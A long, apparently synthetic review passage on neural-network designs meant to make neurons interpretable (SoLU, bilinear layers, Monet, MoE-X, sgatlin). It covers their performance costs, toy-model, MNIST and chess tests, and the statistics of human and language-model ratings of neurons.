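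Expert layers made better use of compute than GeLU or SwiGLU blocks. Schug reports in the abstract that sgatlin improves perplexity across the budgets, but more cautiously calls it competitive in the main text. The figures for variants of the layer are clearer. At the largest budget, a model with 1.2 billion parameters reached a perplexity of 18.19. Adding an activation function to the neurons raised this by 13–16%, to between 20.64 and 21.09 depending on the function. In this design, leaving out the activation function therefore improves performance as well as simplifying the algebra. Replacing the router with PEER's made almost no difference, giving a perplexity of 18.30.

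These were small training runs, even though the largest models had 4 billion parameters. Training an ordinary model takes about six operations per parameter per token, so TinyLlama's original training took around 2 × 10²² FLOPs, over 3,000 times Schug's largest budget. Schug also notes that equal compute doesn't mean equal time, because current hardware is built for dense computation. A developer would also need memory to store billions of mostly inactive parameters, which a comparison at equal compute doesn't count.

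### What a spliced-in SAE measures

Park and colleagues contrast Monet's small deficit with the much larger drop they found with SAEs. When they replaced the MLP outputs of Gemma 2 2B, a released model, with reconstructions from existing SAEs, its average zero-shot score fell from 0.571 to 0.473. With residual-stream SAEs instead, it fell to 0.337, barely better than guessing. Yang and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small, whose perplexity on OpenWebText rose from 22.83 to 31.60 with an SAE in place.

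Reading the activations h with an SAE leaves the model unchanged, so its score stays at 0.571. The drops come from splicing, which replaces h with the reconstruction ĥ and so passes the SAE's omissions and distortions on to later layers.

Even changing a feature doesn't require a full splice. If f contains the original feature strengths and f′ the edited ones, we can add only the difference to the original activations:

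h′ = h + W_d(f′ − f)

If we change nothing, f′ equals f and the model behaves exactly as before. The parts of h that the SAE did not capture remain in place.

The drop does show how much useful information the reconstructions lose, and therefore how incomplete the SAE's description is. Monet's deficit, by contrast, would affect every user of the model. An SAE directly requires only extra training, which in this case took 8 billion tokens. The spliced Gemma model is also a poor comparison for Monet, because Gemma's original training used 2 trillion tokens, 20 times as many as Monet's.

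### Repeats by other groups

The best-supported finding is that bilinear blocks perform about as well as SwiGLU. Shazeer, Pearce and colleagues, and Riggs each compared the two on different data and found small differences or none. No second group appears to have repeated the TinyLlama conversion, the SoLU comparison on language, Monet's benchmark tests, or the perplexity measurements of MoE-X and sgatlin. Schug's experiments give some independent support to PEER, one of the expert layers that outperformed dense blocks at equal compute.

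Yang and colleagues retested several designs on records of chess games, using eight-layer models with equal active parameters. An ordinary GeLU model had a validation loss of 0.213. SoLU was slightly worse at 0.216, as was PEER at 0.214. Monet's horizontal version scored 0.210, better than the 0.212 of its vertical version, contrary to Park and colleagues' results on language. The Switch Transformer also scored 0.212. MoE-X scored 0.211, but it started from the weights of a dense model, which may explain part of its result.

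The retest makes a large hidden drop in performance less likely, at least for small models. A repeat on language is still needed, because chess records use only 32 characters and follow strict rules. The retest also didn't include a true bilinear layer. GEGLU had the lowest loss, at 0.209. Yang and colleagues group it with bilinear layers, but it passes one of its projections through GeLU.

The table below gives the largest test of each design. "Parameters" means total parameters unless it says otherwise.

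| Design | Largest scale tested | Held equal | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU without LayerNorm | Several sizes | Parameters, training settings | Like a model 30–50% smaller |
| SoLU with LayerNorm | 50 billion parameters | Parameters, training settings | Worth 0.95–1.05 times its size across all sizes; under 1% slower |
| Bilinear MLP blocks | About 500 million parameters | Final loss, attention type | About as much data as SwiGLU; in a 30-million-parameter test, 0.016 nats worse at equal data and 0.001 at equal time |
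| Bilinear MLP blocks and attention | About 500 million parameters | Final loss | About 4% more data, with about 10% more parameters |
| SwiGLU model converted to bilinear | 1.1 billion parameters | Parameters, 400 million tokens of further training | About 0.05 nats, still shrinking |
| Monet, vertical | 4.1 billion parameters | Data; parameters only roughly (8% more in Monet) | 0.9 points of accuracy zero-shot, 1.7 with five examples |
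| MoE-X, against an ordinary MoE | 555 million active parameters | Number and size of experts, data | From 4% lower to 1–3% higher perplexity, depending on the text |
| sgatlin | 4 billion parameters, few of them active | Training compute | No loss in perplexity against dense blocks; more memory, and unknown training time |

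## Tests where the right answer is known: toy models, digits and chess

Matched runs show how much performance a redesign loses, but it is harder to measure how much more readable the model becomes, because nobody has a list of the features a language model should represent. If one person labels a neuron "legal language" and another disagrees, there is no known right answer to check against. Researchers therefore also test designs on tasks where the right answer is known: synthetic data whose features they chose themselves, images labelled by a secret rule, and chess, where the moves so far determine which piece stands on which square.

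### Synthetic features and one hidden layer

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, created 512 synthetic features. Each appears in one example out of 64, with a strength between 0 and 1, so a typical example contains eight. A fixed random matrix P squeezes the 512 strengths f into 64 numbers, much as a residual stream may hold more features than it has dimensions. A small network then has to recover them:

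y = W₂ ReLU(W₁Pf + b)

Training minimises the squared error ‖f − y‖².

Because the features are known, Jermyn and colleagues could present each one alone and record how every neuron responded. They scored a neuron by dividing its largest response by the sum of all its responses. For example, a neuron that responds with 0.9 to one feature and 0.1 to another scores 0.9. They called a neuron monosemantic only if it scored above 0.999.

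Networks with 1,024 neurons reached the same loss at different learning rates but differed greatly in how readable they were. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the other four had neurons scoring between 0.9 and 0.999.

The monosemantic neurons had negative biases. This makes sense because random directions in 64 dimensions typically overlap by about ⅛, so a neuron for one feature also receives a little input from many others. A negative bias keeps these small inputs from activating the neuron.

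Jermyn and colleagues turned this observation into a method. They started the biases around −1, so low that no neuron was active and the network couldn't learn. They then let the biases shrink slowly towards zero until neurons began to respond, and switched the shrinking off for the second half of training. This produced highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate, with about the same loss as before. About 65 polysemantic neurons remained, roughly one for each of the 64 input dimensions. These neurons could be explained only as a group. Together they raised every output slightly in proportion to the apparent strength of its feature, since even a faint feature might be real.

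The method didn't transfer perfectly to a harder task, computing the absolute values of the features. Monosemantic networks had a lower loss than polysemantic ones on this task, but training often failed to find them unless the biases shrank more slowly. Jermyn and colleagues also tried SoLU, which behaved so differently that they stopped without a clear result.

Networks that started with negative biases had a slightly higher loss than those that didn't at 256 to 512 neurons, but a slightly lower loss when there were more neurons than features. Wider layers need more computation, though. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce this by removing connections at random, but the loss rose so much that fully connected layers did better for the same compute. Expert layers are a less crude way to reduce the computation a wide layer needs.

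### Superposition in small expert layers

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested whether experts reduce superposition. Their input x lists the feature strengths directly. Each expert compresses it to m numbers and then tries to restore it:

h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

A router picks k experts for each input and adds up their weighted reconstructions. If an expert represents a feature, the matching column of its W has a length of about 1, and otherwise about 0. The sum of the squared lengths, ‖W‖², therefore roughly counts the expert's features. Chaudhari and colleagues divide it by m and average over experts:

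features per dimension = (1/k) Σ pₑ ‖Wₑ‖² / m

Here pₑ measures how much the router uses expert e. A result above 1 means the layer represents more features than it has dimensions, which requires superposition.

One experiment used 100 features to compare an ordinary network with 20 dimensions to layers that divided 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The ordinary network had the most features per dimension, and this ratio fell as the number of experts rose. Features in different experts can't interfere with each other, so each feature competes with fewer others. The ordinary network had the lowest loss throughout, although the gap narrowed with more experts.

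Chaudhari and colleagues attribute the reduction to network sparsity, the ratio of active to total experts. But this ratio was ¼, ⅕ and ¼ in the three expert layers, so it can't explain why 20 experts had less superposition than 4. In other experiments, they kept one expert active and raised the total from one to as many as three. The additional experts mostly showed less superposition, but each was as large as the original network, so the layer also gained parameters. The results support using more experts but don't show that the ratio itself reduces superposition.

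The measure also has problems. If we shorten the three directions of the triangle from the first section to a squared length of ⅔ each, they still overlap, but their squared lengths add up to 2, so the two dimensions appear to hold one feature each. The paper also gives two definitions of pₑ. One is the probability that the router uses the expert, which adds up to k across experts, and the other is the expert's average share of the router's weight, which adds up to 1. If the experiments used the weights, dividing by k made the score of the 20-expert layer, which had five active experts, five times too low. This wouldn't affect the 4-expert layer, which had only one active expert, and that layer also had less superposition than the ordinary network.

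Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" to mean free of superposition. They apply no activation function to the hidden vector h, so its coordinates are not a privileged basis. The result doesn't show whether single neurons are readable, unless an expert has only one dimension.

The router's starting weights also mattered. In layers with ten experts of ten dimensions each, Chaudhari and colleagues either set these weights at random or assigned a group of features to each expert at the start. Across 100 trained models of each kind, 46% of experts had no clean feature (one free of superposition) after a random start, compared with 34% after an assigned start. When an input contained only an expert's own clean feature, the router always sent it to that expert after an assigned start. After a random start, it did so 67% of the time for experts with one clean feature.

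Even with assigned features, experts had on average only one clean feature for every ten dimensions. The features that counted most in the loss were clean, and the others were in superposition. When all features counted equally, all of them were in superposition.

### Why cross-entropy may favour mixed neurons

Bricken and colleagues originally expected that they could design superposition away at the price of a much higher loss. They changed their minds after their models with one active hidden unit turned out to have polysemantic neurons anyway. In the first section's example, a single on-off neuron serves four equally common features, each of which calls for a different next token. Cross-entropy favours a neuron that fires for two of them. Under squared error, the same two solutions tie:

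| Neuron fires for | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 0.69 | 0.5 |

If the neuron fires only for A, the squared error is 0 for A. When the token is one of the other three, the best prediction is ⅓ for each of them, which gives an error of ⅔ each time. The average over all four tokens is ½. If the neuron fires for A and B, the error is ½ for every token.

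Cross-entropy breaks the tie because it rewards information. In this example, a neuron that fires a fraction p of the time lowers the loss by

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

A neuron lowers the loss most when its probability of firing, p, is ½. Suppose there are 100 such features, each present 1% of the time. A neuron that fires for one of them lowers the loss by 0.056 nats, while a neuron that fires for fifty lowers it by 0.69. The pressure to share neurons is thus strongest for rare features, which also favour superposition.

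The example assumes that neurons are scarce. If the layer had four neurons and one was active at a time, each feature could have its own neuron and the predictions would be perfect, so sharing couldn't improve them. A wide expert layer might therefore avoid the problem, at least for features common enough to get a neuron.

The toy experiments don't show that it does, because both Jermyn et al. and Chaudhari et al. trained on squared error. Bricken et al., who include Jermyn, had already said that their argument doesn't apply to this loss, since it can be the same for monosemantic and polysemantic solutions. To answer their argument, researchers would have to train expert layers on cross-entropy and compare the neurons with known features. The chess experiments come closest to this.

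### Strokes in handwritten digits

Bilinear layers avoid the argument because people read their eigenvectors instead of their neurons. Pearce and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Their classifier turns the pixels into a vector, applies one bilinear layer and computes a score for each digit. Each digit therefore has its own interaction matrix, and researchers can map its eigenvectors back to pixels and view them as pictures.

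The eigenvectors mostly look like parts of digits when drawn as pictures. For the digit 5, the two with the largest positive eigenvalues match the horizontal stroke at the top in slightly different positions, and the next two match the bottom. Eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues match evidence against a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues are large enough to matter.

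These pictures can help explain single decisions. The model mistook one 2 for a 7 because the digit's flat top and steep diagonal matched the main eigenvector for 7 better than the curved eigenvectors for 2. The positive eigenvectors for 5, 6 and 8 responded about equally to a badly drawn 5, but the model classified it correctly because the negative eigenvectors suppressed 5 the least.

When Pearce and colleagues retrained models of the same size, the top eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 between runs, and larger models tended to be more consistent. Keeping only a few eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%.

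But eigenvectors that are consistent across runs can still be misleading, because two runs on the same images can pick up the same quirk. Without precautions, the eigenvectors focused on stray pixels that happened to help with the training images. Pearce and colleagues got clean strokes by adding random noise to the images during training, whereas dropout, another common remedy for overfitting, had little effect. The readable pictures therefore depend on the training method as well as the bilinear layer. MNIST labels the digits but not the strokes, so a person still has to judge whether a picture looks like the top of a 5.

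### A hidden labelling rule

In 2023 Stephen Casper set a puzzle with a better answer key. He labelled MNIST images by a secret rule, trained a small convolutional network on the labels, and challenged people to find the rule. An image counted as "true" if it closely resembled one particular picture of a 1, or the same picture with light and dark reversed.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, worked out the rule from the original network. According to Pearce and colleagues, this took several methods, careful thought, the original dataset and a hint about what to look for.

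Eigendecomposition doesn't work on the original network, so Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear model on the same task. They computed the interaction matrix for the difference between its two outputs and found one large positive eigenvalue, with the rest at or close to zero. Its eigenvector was the similarity test, with the target picture as the positive part and the reversed picture as the negative. Two minor eigenvectors seemed to fit chance patterns in the training data and disappeared with stronger regularisation.

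This is impressive, but the rule suits a bilinear layer unusually well. The positive and negative parts of one eigenvector can match the target and its reversal, so that eigenvector and a threshold can express almost the whole rule. The threshold had to come from biases, which Pearce and colleagues otherwise found unnecessary. A rule such as "the digit is a prime number" would probably need many more eigenvectors.

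Retraining also changed the problem. Pearce and colleagues say they could extract the rule from the weights without knowing the dataset, but training the bilinear model required the labelled images. They recovered the rule behind the labels but did not explain the original network, and a network may not have learned the rule that produced its labels. In a second puzzle, researchers explained how a small transformer worked without finding its labelling function. Casper counts that puzzle as solved "with some reservations" in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*.

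### Reading a chessboard from neurons

Chess allows a similar test on a language model. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used a model trained on 16 million human games, written as text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The model was never given a board, but 99.8% of the moves it predicted were legal. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, could recover the positions of the pieces. The activations therefore contain this information, but it may be spread over many neurons.

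Karvonen and colleagues designed their scores for SAEs, and Yang and colleagues applied them to neurons. With 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece, there are 768 yes-or-no properties, such as "a white knight is on f3". For each one, they look for the single neuron that predicts it best. A neuron predicts "yes" when its activation exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum, and they grade it by its F1 score:

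F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of "yes" predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that the neuron finds. Suppose a white knight is on f3 in 100 positions and a neuron predicts it in 80, of which 60 are correct. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 score is 0.67. Coverage is the best F1 score that any neuron and threshold achieve, averaged over all 768 properties.

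A second score, reconstruction, combines neurons. It marks a property as present if any neuron that predicts it with at least 95% precision is active. If ten neurons each detect a different tenth of the positions with a knight on f3, and none is active when there is no knight there, coverage for this property is only 0.18, but reconstruction is perfect.

Both scores have baselines above zero. A neuron that is always active has perfect recall, so for a property that holds in half of all positions it gets an F1 score of 0.67 even though it doesn't distinguish those positions from the rest. Wider layers also have more neurons from which to choose the best. Differences between models of the same width are therefore easier to interpret than the scores themselves.

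Yang and colleagues first varied the width of ordinary MLP blocks in an eight-layer model. Coverage rose with width, and widening only the hidden layer helped more than widening the whole model. Coverage reached 0.53 with a hidden layer 16 times as wide as the residual stream, compared with 0.45 for a model with the usual factor of 4 and an SAE with 4,096 features.

Yang and colleagues describe these two as having similar numbers of parameters, but their dimensions imply about 75 million for the wide model and about 25 million for the narrow one, plus 4 million for the SAE. The totals come close only if each of the eight layers gets its own SAE. The wide layer also had 8,192 neurons to choose from, twice the number of SAE features. So the result shows that width can help without an SAE, but not that width is a better use of parameters than an SAE.

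The evidence on sparsity is mixed. Yang and colleagues report that replacing GeLU with ReLU, or keeping only the most active neurons, usually raised coverage. But in their main comparison, at equal active parameters, ReLU did worse than GeLU:

| Design | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| GeLU | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| ReLU | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| GEGLU | 0.255 | 0.394 |
| SoLU | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Monet, horizontal | 0.312 | 0.528 |
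| Monet, vertical | 0.283 | 0.482 |
| PEER | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Switch Transformer | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |

SoLU, Monet and PEER all scored below the ordinary GeLU model on both measures. Yang and colleagues concluded that many claims of improved interpretability lack strong evidence, which is a fair warning, especially for PEER's single-neuron experts. SoLU's low scores may be partly due to how its activations were measured. If Yang and colleagues measured them before the LayerNorm, a fixed threshold would work badly, because the same value can have very different effects on different tokens. The test is less relevant to Monet, whose units of meaning are supposed to be experts rather than neurons, and irrelevant to bilinear layers, since GEGLU isn't one.

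MoE-X barely beat the Switch Transformer on coverage but did much better on reconstruction. Most of the reconstruction gain came from using ReLU in the experts. That change alone raised reconstruction from 0.734 to 0.829 and slightly lowered coverage. With GeLU experts, the sparsity-based router lowered coverage to 0.404 and hardly changed reconstruction.

The results also depend on MoE-X's head start from dense weights, which Yang and colleagues gave it because each expert otherwise sees only a quarter of the tokens:

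| Training | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense model, trained for longer | 0.377 | 0.674 |
| MoE-X from scratch | 0.398 | 0.657 |
| MoE-X from dense weights | 0.428 | 0.840 |

When trained from scratch, MoE-X had slightly better coverage but worse reconstruction than the dense model with extra training. It had a large advantage in reconstruction only with the head start. Longer training may help in general, because coverage in an ordinary model kept rising after its loss had levelled off. Jermyn and colleagues saw the same in their toy networks when some features were much rarer than others. They thought the networks were still learning the rarest features, which gained their own neurons but hardly affected the loss.

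Unlike the toy networks, the chess models learned to predict the next token, so their results are relevant to the argument about cross-entropy. MoE-X had 16,384 neurons, about 21 for each of the 768 board properties, yet the best neuron for a property had an average F1 score of only 0.43. A wide, sparse layer thus didn't produce a clean neuron for most properties. Bricken and colleagues would predict this, but it doesn't prove them right, because the model may use its neurons for other features. The Switch Transformer and MoE-X did improve on the dense model, which is consistent with Bricken and colleagues' argument.

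### From known features to language

The most favourable toy results required more neurons than features, which is unlikely in language. Bricken and colleagues' largest SAE had 256 features for every neuron. An SAE's features need not match the model's own, but a ratio close to that would put language far outside the range in which monosemantic neurons did not increase the loss. The synthetic features were also independent of each other, whereas words and topics occur together in complicated ways. Jermyn and colleagues' finding that equally good networks can differ in readability is more likely to carry over, since it requires only that different solutions can reach the same loss. However, nobody has shown that training a large language model with negative starting biases produces the more readable network.

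The digit results carry over less directly to language models. The eigenvectors were easy to interpret because each input was a picture that people could look at and each output was a digit, but a middle layer of a language model has neither.

Chess is the closest of these tests to language, despite its tiny alphabet and strict rules, but the scores only count properties on a prepared list. A neuron that responded perfectly to "the white king is in danger" would add nothing to the score, although a chess player would easily understand it. Nobody could confidently write even an incomplete list of this kind for English. When Yang and colleagues tested MoE-X on ordinary text, they had one language model describe each neuron and measured how well a language model could use the description to predict when the neuron was active.

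## Ratings of neurons by people and by language models

Ordinary text provides no ground truth for what a language model's neurons represent, so researchers have to judge from the texts that activate them whether the neurons are readable. Elhage and colleagues did this themselves for SoLU, and Yang and colleagues used a language model for MoE-X. Such ratings are irrelevant to bilinear layers, whose hidden units aren't meant to be readable.

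### The blinded SoLU experiment

Establishing what a neuron does can take a lot of work. Elhage and colleagues cite researchers who used two papers and seven lines of evidence to understand a handful of curve-detecting neurons in an image model. To compare hundreds of neurons, Elhage and colleagues measured only whether someone who looks at a neuron briefly finds a plausible interpretation of it.

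The experiment included SoLU models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers, and an ordinary model of each size. Raters judged 60 random neurons from each of the ten models, 600 in total. For each neuron, a rater saw about 20 snippets of text, each a few paragraphs long, that contained tokens on which the neuron was highly active. Shades of red showed how active it was on each token. The rater had one or two minutes to look for a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music. The neuron passed if that rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

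The three raters were authors of the paper and had a reason to want SoLU to do well, so they rated the neurons in random order without knowing which model each one came from.

In the models with up to 40 layers, about 35% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons passed. At 64 layers, the figures were 33% and 42%.

Blinding protects the comparison from favouritism, but individual ratings can still be wrong. Two minutes may be too short to spot a complicated pattern, and a pattern that looks clear may be wrong. The raters also saw few negative examples, meaning text that fits the pattern but doesn't activate the neuron. Suppose a neuron responds to "apple" only in recipes. If all 20 snippets are recipes, a rater might reasonably write "the word apple" and never learn that the neuron doesn't activate on news about the computer company.

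### What 60 neurons can show

If a share p of n randomly chosen neurons pass, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 35% of 60 neurons this is 6.2 percentage points, and for 60% it is 6.3. The standard error of the gap between them is √(6.2² + 6.3²), or 8.8 points. Nearly twice this amount in either direction gives a 95% confidence interval:

| Models | Neurons per design | Ordinary | SoLU | Gap in points | 95% interval |
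|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One size, up to 40 layers | 60 | about 35% | about 60% | 25 | 8 to 42 |
| All four sizes up to 40 layers | 240 | about 35% | about 60% | 25 | 16 to 34 |
| 64 layers | 60 | 33% | 42% | 8 | −9 to 26 |

The gain in the smaller models is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance. At 64 layers, the gap is only five neurons, 25 against 20. This is compatible with SoLU having no effect at that size, and barely compatible with the 25-point gain seen in the smaller models.

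Elhage and colleagues describe a sharp transition at around 50 billion parameters, but the evidence for a smaller gain is fairly weak too. The gains of 25 and 8 points differ by 1.7 standard errors, and a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in eleven. The evidence that SoLU neurons became harder to label is stronger, since the drop from 60% to 42% is 2.6 standard errors.

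They suggest two explanations. Neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which people can't recognise in two minutes, and the 64-layer model did seem to them to have such neurons. But we might then expect fewer neurons in ordinary models to pass as well, and their pass rate hardly changed. Alternatively, something about very deep models or their training may weaken SoLU's effect. Giving raters more time with the same neurons would help to distinguish the two explanations.

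### The LayerNorm control and the strict rater

Elhage and colleagues also rated 60 neurons from their 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU, to separate the effects of the two. The pass rate for these neurons was about halfway between those for the ordinary and SoLU models.

This suggests that LayerNorm provides some of the benefit by itself, which is plausible because it lets strong neurons weaken the others even without SoLU. But 60 neurons are too few to measure how much. A pass rate of about 47% is within sampling error of both 35% and 60%, so LayerNorm could be responsible for anywhere from none to all of the gain.

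The raters also disagreed about how many ordinary neurons should pass. Two of them passed about 40% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons. The third passed the same share of SoLU neurons but only about 20% of ordinary ones. When the raters discussed this after the experiment, the third seemed to have a higher standard and to be less willing to ignore small activations. SoLU's advantage may therefore be larger under a stricter definition of "interpretable", though Elhage and colleagues hesitated to conclude much from one rater.

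SoLU's advantage may also come partly from how the activations were displayed. The red shading showed activations before the LayerNorm, where the softmax has already shrunk many weak values. A rater who objects to small activations would notice fewer of them in a SoLU model, even if the LayerNorm later restores their effect. Because the softmax denominator cancels in the LayerNorm, researchers could display the same neurons with and without the denominator and compare the ratings to measure the effect of the display.

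### What the readable neurons responded to

Elhage and colleagues also looked informally for interesting neurons in the SoLU models. They did not systematically compare these neurons with those in ordinary models, but said they had been unable to find most of these kinds before.

One neuron in the one-layer model appeared to be active precisely on base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of mixed-case letters and digits. Its output weights provided a second check, because a neuron in a one-layer model affects only the prediction of the next token, and these weights show which tokens it makes more likely. This neuron made fragments of random mixed-case strings more likely and common English words less likely. Other neurons responded to text in capitals and to numbers followed by a comma.

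In larger models, the kind of neuron depended on the layer:

| Layers | Apparent role | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Combine tokens into words, or distinguish uses of the same token | "ing" at the end of "Trend\|ing"; "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, with one neuron for each; "<" in Python, in chat logs and in HTML |
| Middle | Represent more abstract ideas | Numbers that count people, but not other things; clauses that describe music |
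| Late | Split words back into tokens for output | After "st", predict "rag", to write "st\|rag\|glers"; after "n", predict "app", to write "n\|app\|ies" |

The neurons in the first MLP layers were perhaps the most useful discovery. Elhage and colleagues had made almost no progress on these layers in ordinary models despite considerable effort, but they easily understood many of the neurons in SoLU models. They also saw neurons split as models grew. For example, a small model had one neuron for hexadecimal numbers, while a larger model had several neurons for particular hexadecimal characters.

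They said they weren't highly confident in most of these interpretations. The base64 neuron's label has stronger support than the others because the neuron's output weights fit it. A label based only on snippets could be wrong in the ways described above.

### Weak activations before and after LayerNorm

Elhage and colleagues looked for the second tier of features that the LayerNorm might hide by comparing examples from before and after it for a variety of neurons that had seemed interpretable. Many more of the examples from after the LayerNorm failed to fit the interpretation, especially those with weak activations.

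One of the authors then checked a single neuron more carefully, which seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially when they described body parts. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted this description. Among the weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after the LayerNorm than before it.

The check was informal, and he knew which examples came from before the LayerNorm and which from after. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that this could have biased the result, but believed the difference was real because it was so striking. They suspected that many features the model needs are spread across neurons in this way, and worried that someone who looked only at the SoLU activations would wrongly think they understood the whole layer.

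The result supports their suspicion that clean-looking neurons can hide other activity. It is weaker evidence for their claim that these hidden features are harder to study than features in an ordinary model, because they did not sort the weak activations of an ordinary neuron in the same way.

### Why the strongest examples mislead

After publishing the paper, Elhage and colleagues added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about their rating method. The texts that activate a neuron most can show only whether it is monosemantic when strongly active. They had hoped that such a neuron would usually be monosemantic in general, but later experiments made them doubt this. They now call the method "probably not a good guide for architectural experiments" that aim for monosemantic models.

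Suppose a neuron activates ten times as often on chess commentary as on Korean text, but its activations reach at most 4 on chess and 10 on Korean. Its 20 strongest examples could all be Korean, so it would pass the test easily, even though about 91% of its activations are on chess.

The problem is worse when researchers use the method to choose between designs. A design can improve its score by making strong activations cleaner without improving weak ones, and SoLU is meant to favour features that strongly activate a single neuron. In the chess tests, which also included weaker activations, SoLU neurons scored below ordinary GeLU neurons.

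Some later automated methods for SoLU models had the same limitation. *N2G* (2023) describes a program that learns which token patterns activate a neuron from half of its 20 strongest examples, then predicts its activations on the other half. A high score would show that the patterns carry over to similar snippets, but the program is never given text that activates the neuron only weakly. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) uses the same approach on a SoLU model with six layers of 3,072 neurons each. The paper calls SoLU models an "ideal test-bed" because more of their neurons represent a single feature, which the original ratings couldn't establish.

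Bricken and colleagues tried to avoid the problem in their study of SAEs. They divided the range from zero to a neuron's or SAE feature's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from each. One of them then scored 412 intervals from 162 neurons and features, without knowing whether each came from a neuron or a feature. He gave points for a confident and specific hypothesis that fitted both the activations and the effects on the next token. They considered a score above 8 quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons, where 0 means that the rater couldn't form a hypothesis.

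The neurons came from an ordinary one-layer ReLU model. Their median score alone doesn't show that the stricter method led to a different conclusion, because most ordinary neurons had also failed the older test. Most SoLU neurons in the smaller models had passed that test, so rating them across their whole range would be more informative.

### Descriptions written by a language model

People rate neurons too slowly to cover a whole model. At one or two minutes per neuron, one person would need about two and a half to five years of full-time work to rate the 307,200 neurons in the largest GPT-2 model. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) therefore automated the process with GPT-4.

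The method has three steps. First, a language model receives texts with the neuron's activation on each token and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. Second, a language model uses only this description to predict the neuron's activations on other text. Third, a program compares the predictions with the real activations. For example, if the description is "left or right as a body part", the predictions for "She raised her left hand" might be 0, 0, 0, 9 and 1. If the real values are 0, 0, 0, 6 and 0, the correlation is 0.99.

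OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. Just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of 1%, had a description that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI called most of these neurons "not very interesting". Scores improved when the researchers trained models with different activation functions. This supports the general idea behind SoLU, that the activation function affects how easily people or machines can describe neurons.

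However, Bricken and colleagues point out that these scores came from a mixture of each neuron's strongest examples and random text. If a neuron is inactive on most random text, the score mainly measures whether the description distinguishes strong activations from zero. Their own automated scoring took half of its examples from across the activation range and half at random, and Claude still described SAE features significantly better than neurons.

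*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reports a stricter test of GPT-4's descriptions, in which a description should cover all the texts that activate a neuron and no others. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates.

### MoE-X on ordinary text

Yang and colleagues used a simpler test called detection, from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). A language model reads a description of a neuron and several passages, then decides whether each passage activates the neuron, without having to predict how strongly.

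Yang and colleagues tested 1,000 randomly selected neurons or SAE features in one middle layer of each model. The comparison included MoE-X, GPT-2, the Switch Transformer and SAE features from GPT-2 small. They recorded activations on 10 million tokens of web text and used Llama 3.1 70B to write and test a description of each neuron or feature. Llama wrote each description from 20 passages of 32 tokens. To score the description, it classified 100 passages that activated the neuron or feature and 100 that didn't, so guessing would be right half the time.

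The MoE-X paper shows the accuracies in a graph and states in the text that the small MoE-X model matched the SAE features and the medium one surpassed them. It also concludes that MoE-X is more interpretable than ordinary dense models such as GPT-2, but it does not discuss MoE-X's lead over the Switch Transformer on text. That comparison would be the most informative about MoE-X's two changes, the ReLU experts and the router that favours sparse experts.

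If neurons can match SAE features, people could understand a model without the reconstruction errors that an SAE introduces. But the comparison favours MoE-X in some ways. The medium model uses more than four times as many parameters per token as GPT-2 small, the model the SAE was trained on. An SAE trained on a larger model might also have done better. The SAE features also came from the residual stream rather than the hidden activations of an MLP block.

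Another problem with the comparison with GeLU models is deciding when a neuron is active. GeLU outputs are almost never exactly zero, so if "active" means "not zero", almost every passage activates almost every GeLU neuron. Many of the 100 passages labelled active would then contain only negligible activations, and no description could separate them from inactive ones. Yang and colleagues don't give a threshold for GeLU, so part of the difference in scores could come from how "active" was defined.

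Their examples of successful descriptions include abbreviations with dots, currency symbols before numbers, hashtags and repeated punctuation marks. Nearly all of the 15 neurons they list for the small model respond to spelling, punctuation or the format of numbers. One of the few that depend on meaning responds to times of day, such as "morning" and "evening". These 15 may not be typical, but they are much less abstract than the SoLU neuron for numbers of people.

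### Do the scores cover weak activations?

The MoE-X test covers weak activations much better than the SoLU ratings did. Yang and colleagues ranked the passages that activated each neuron by activation strength, divided them into ten equal groups, and took ten passages from each group, so at most a tenth of the active examples come from the strongest group.

Bricken and colleagues instead used intervals of equal width. Suppose a neuron is active on 1,000 passages, with 900 activations between 0 and 1 and 100 between 1 and 10. The method for MoE-X would split the passages into ten groups of 100, nine of which would contain only activations below 1. With ten intervals of equal width, only one would lie below 1. The method for MoE-X therefore weights weak activations by how common they are, while equal intervals give more weight to strong activations, which usually have a larger effect.

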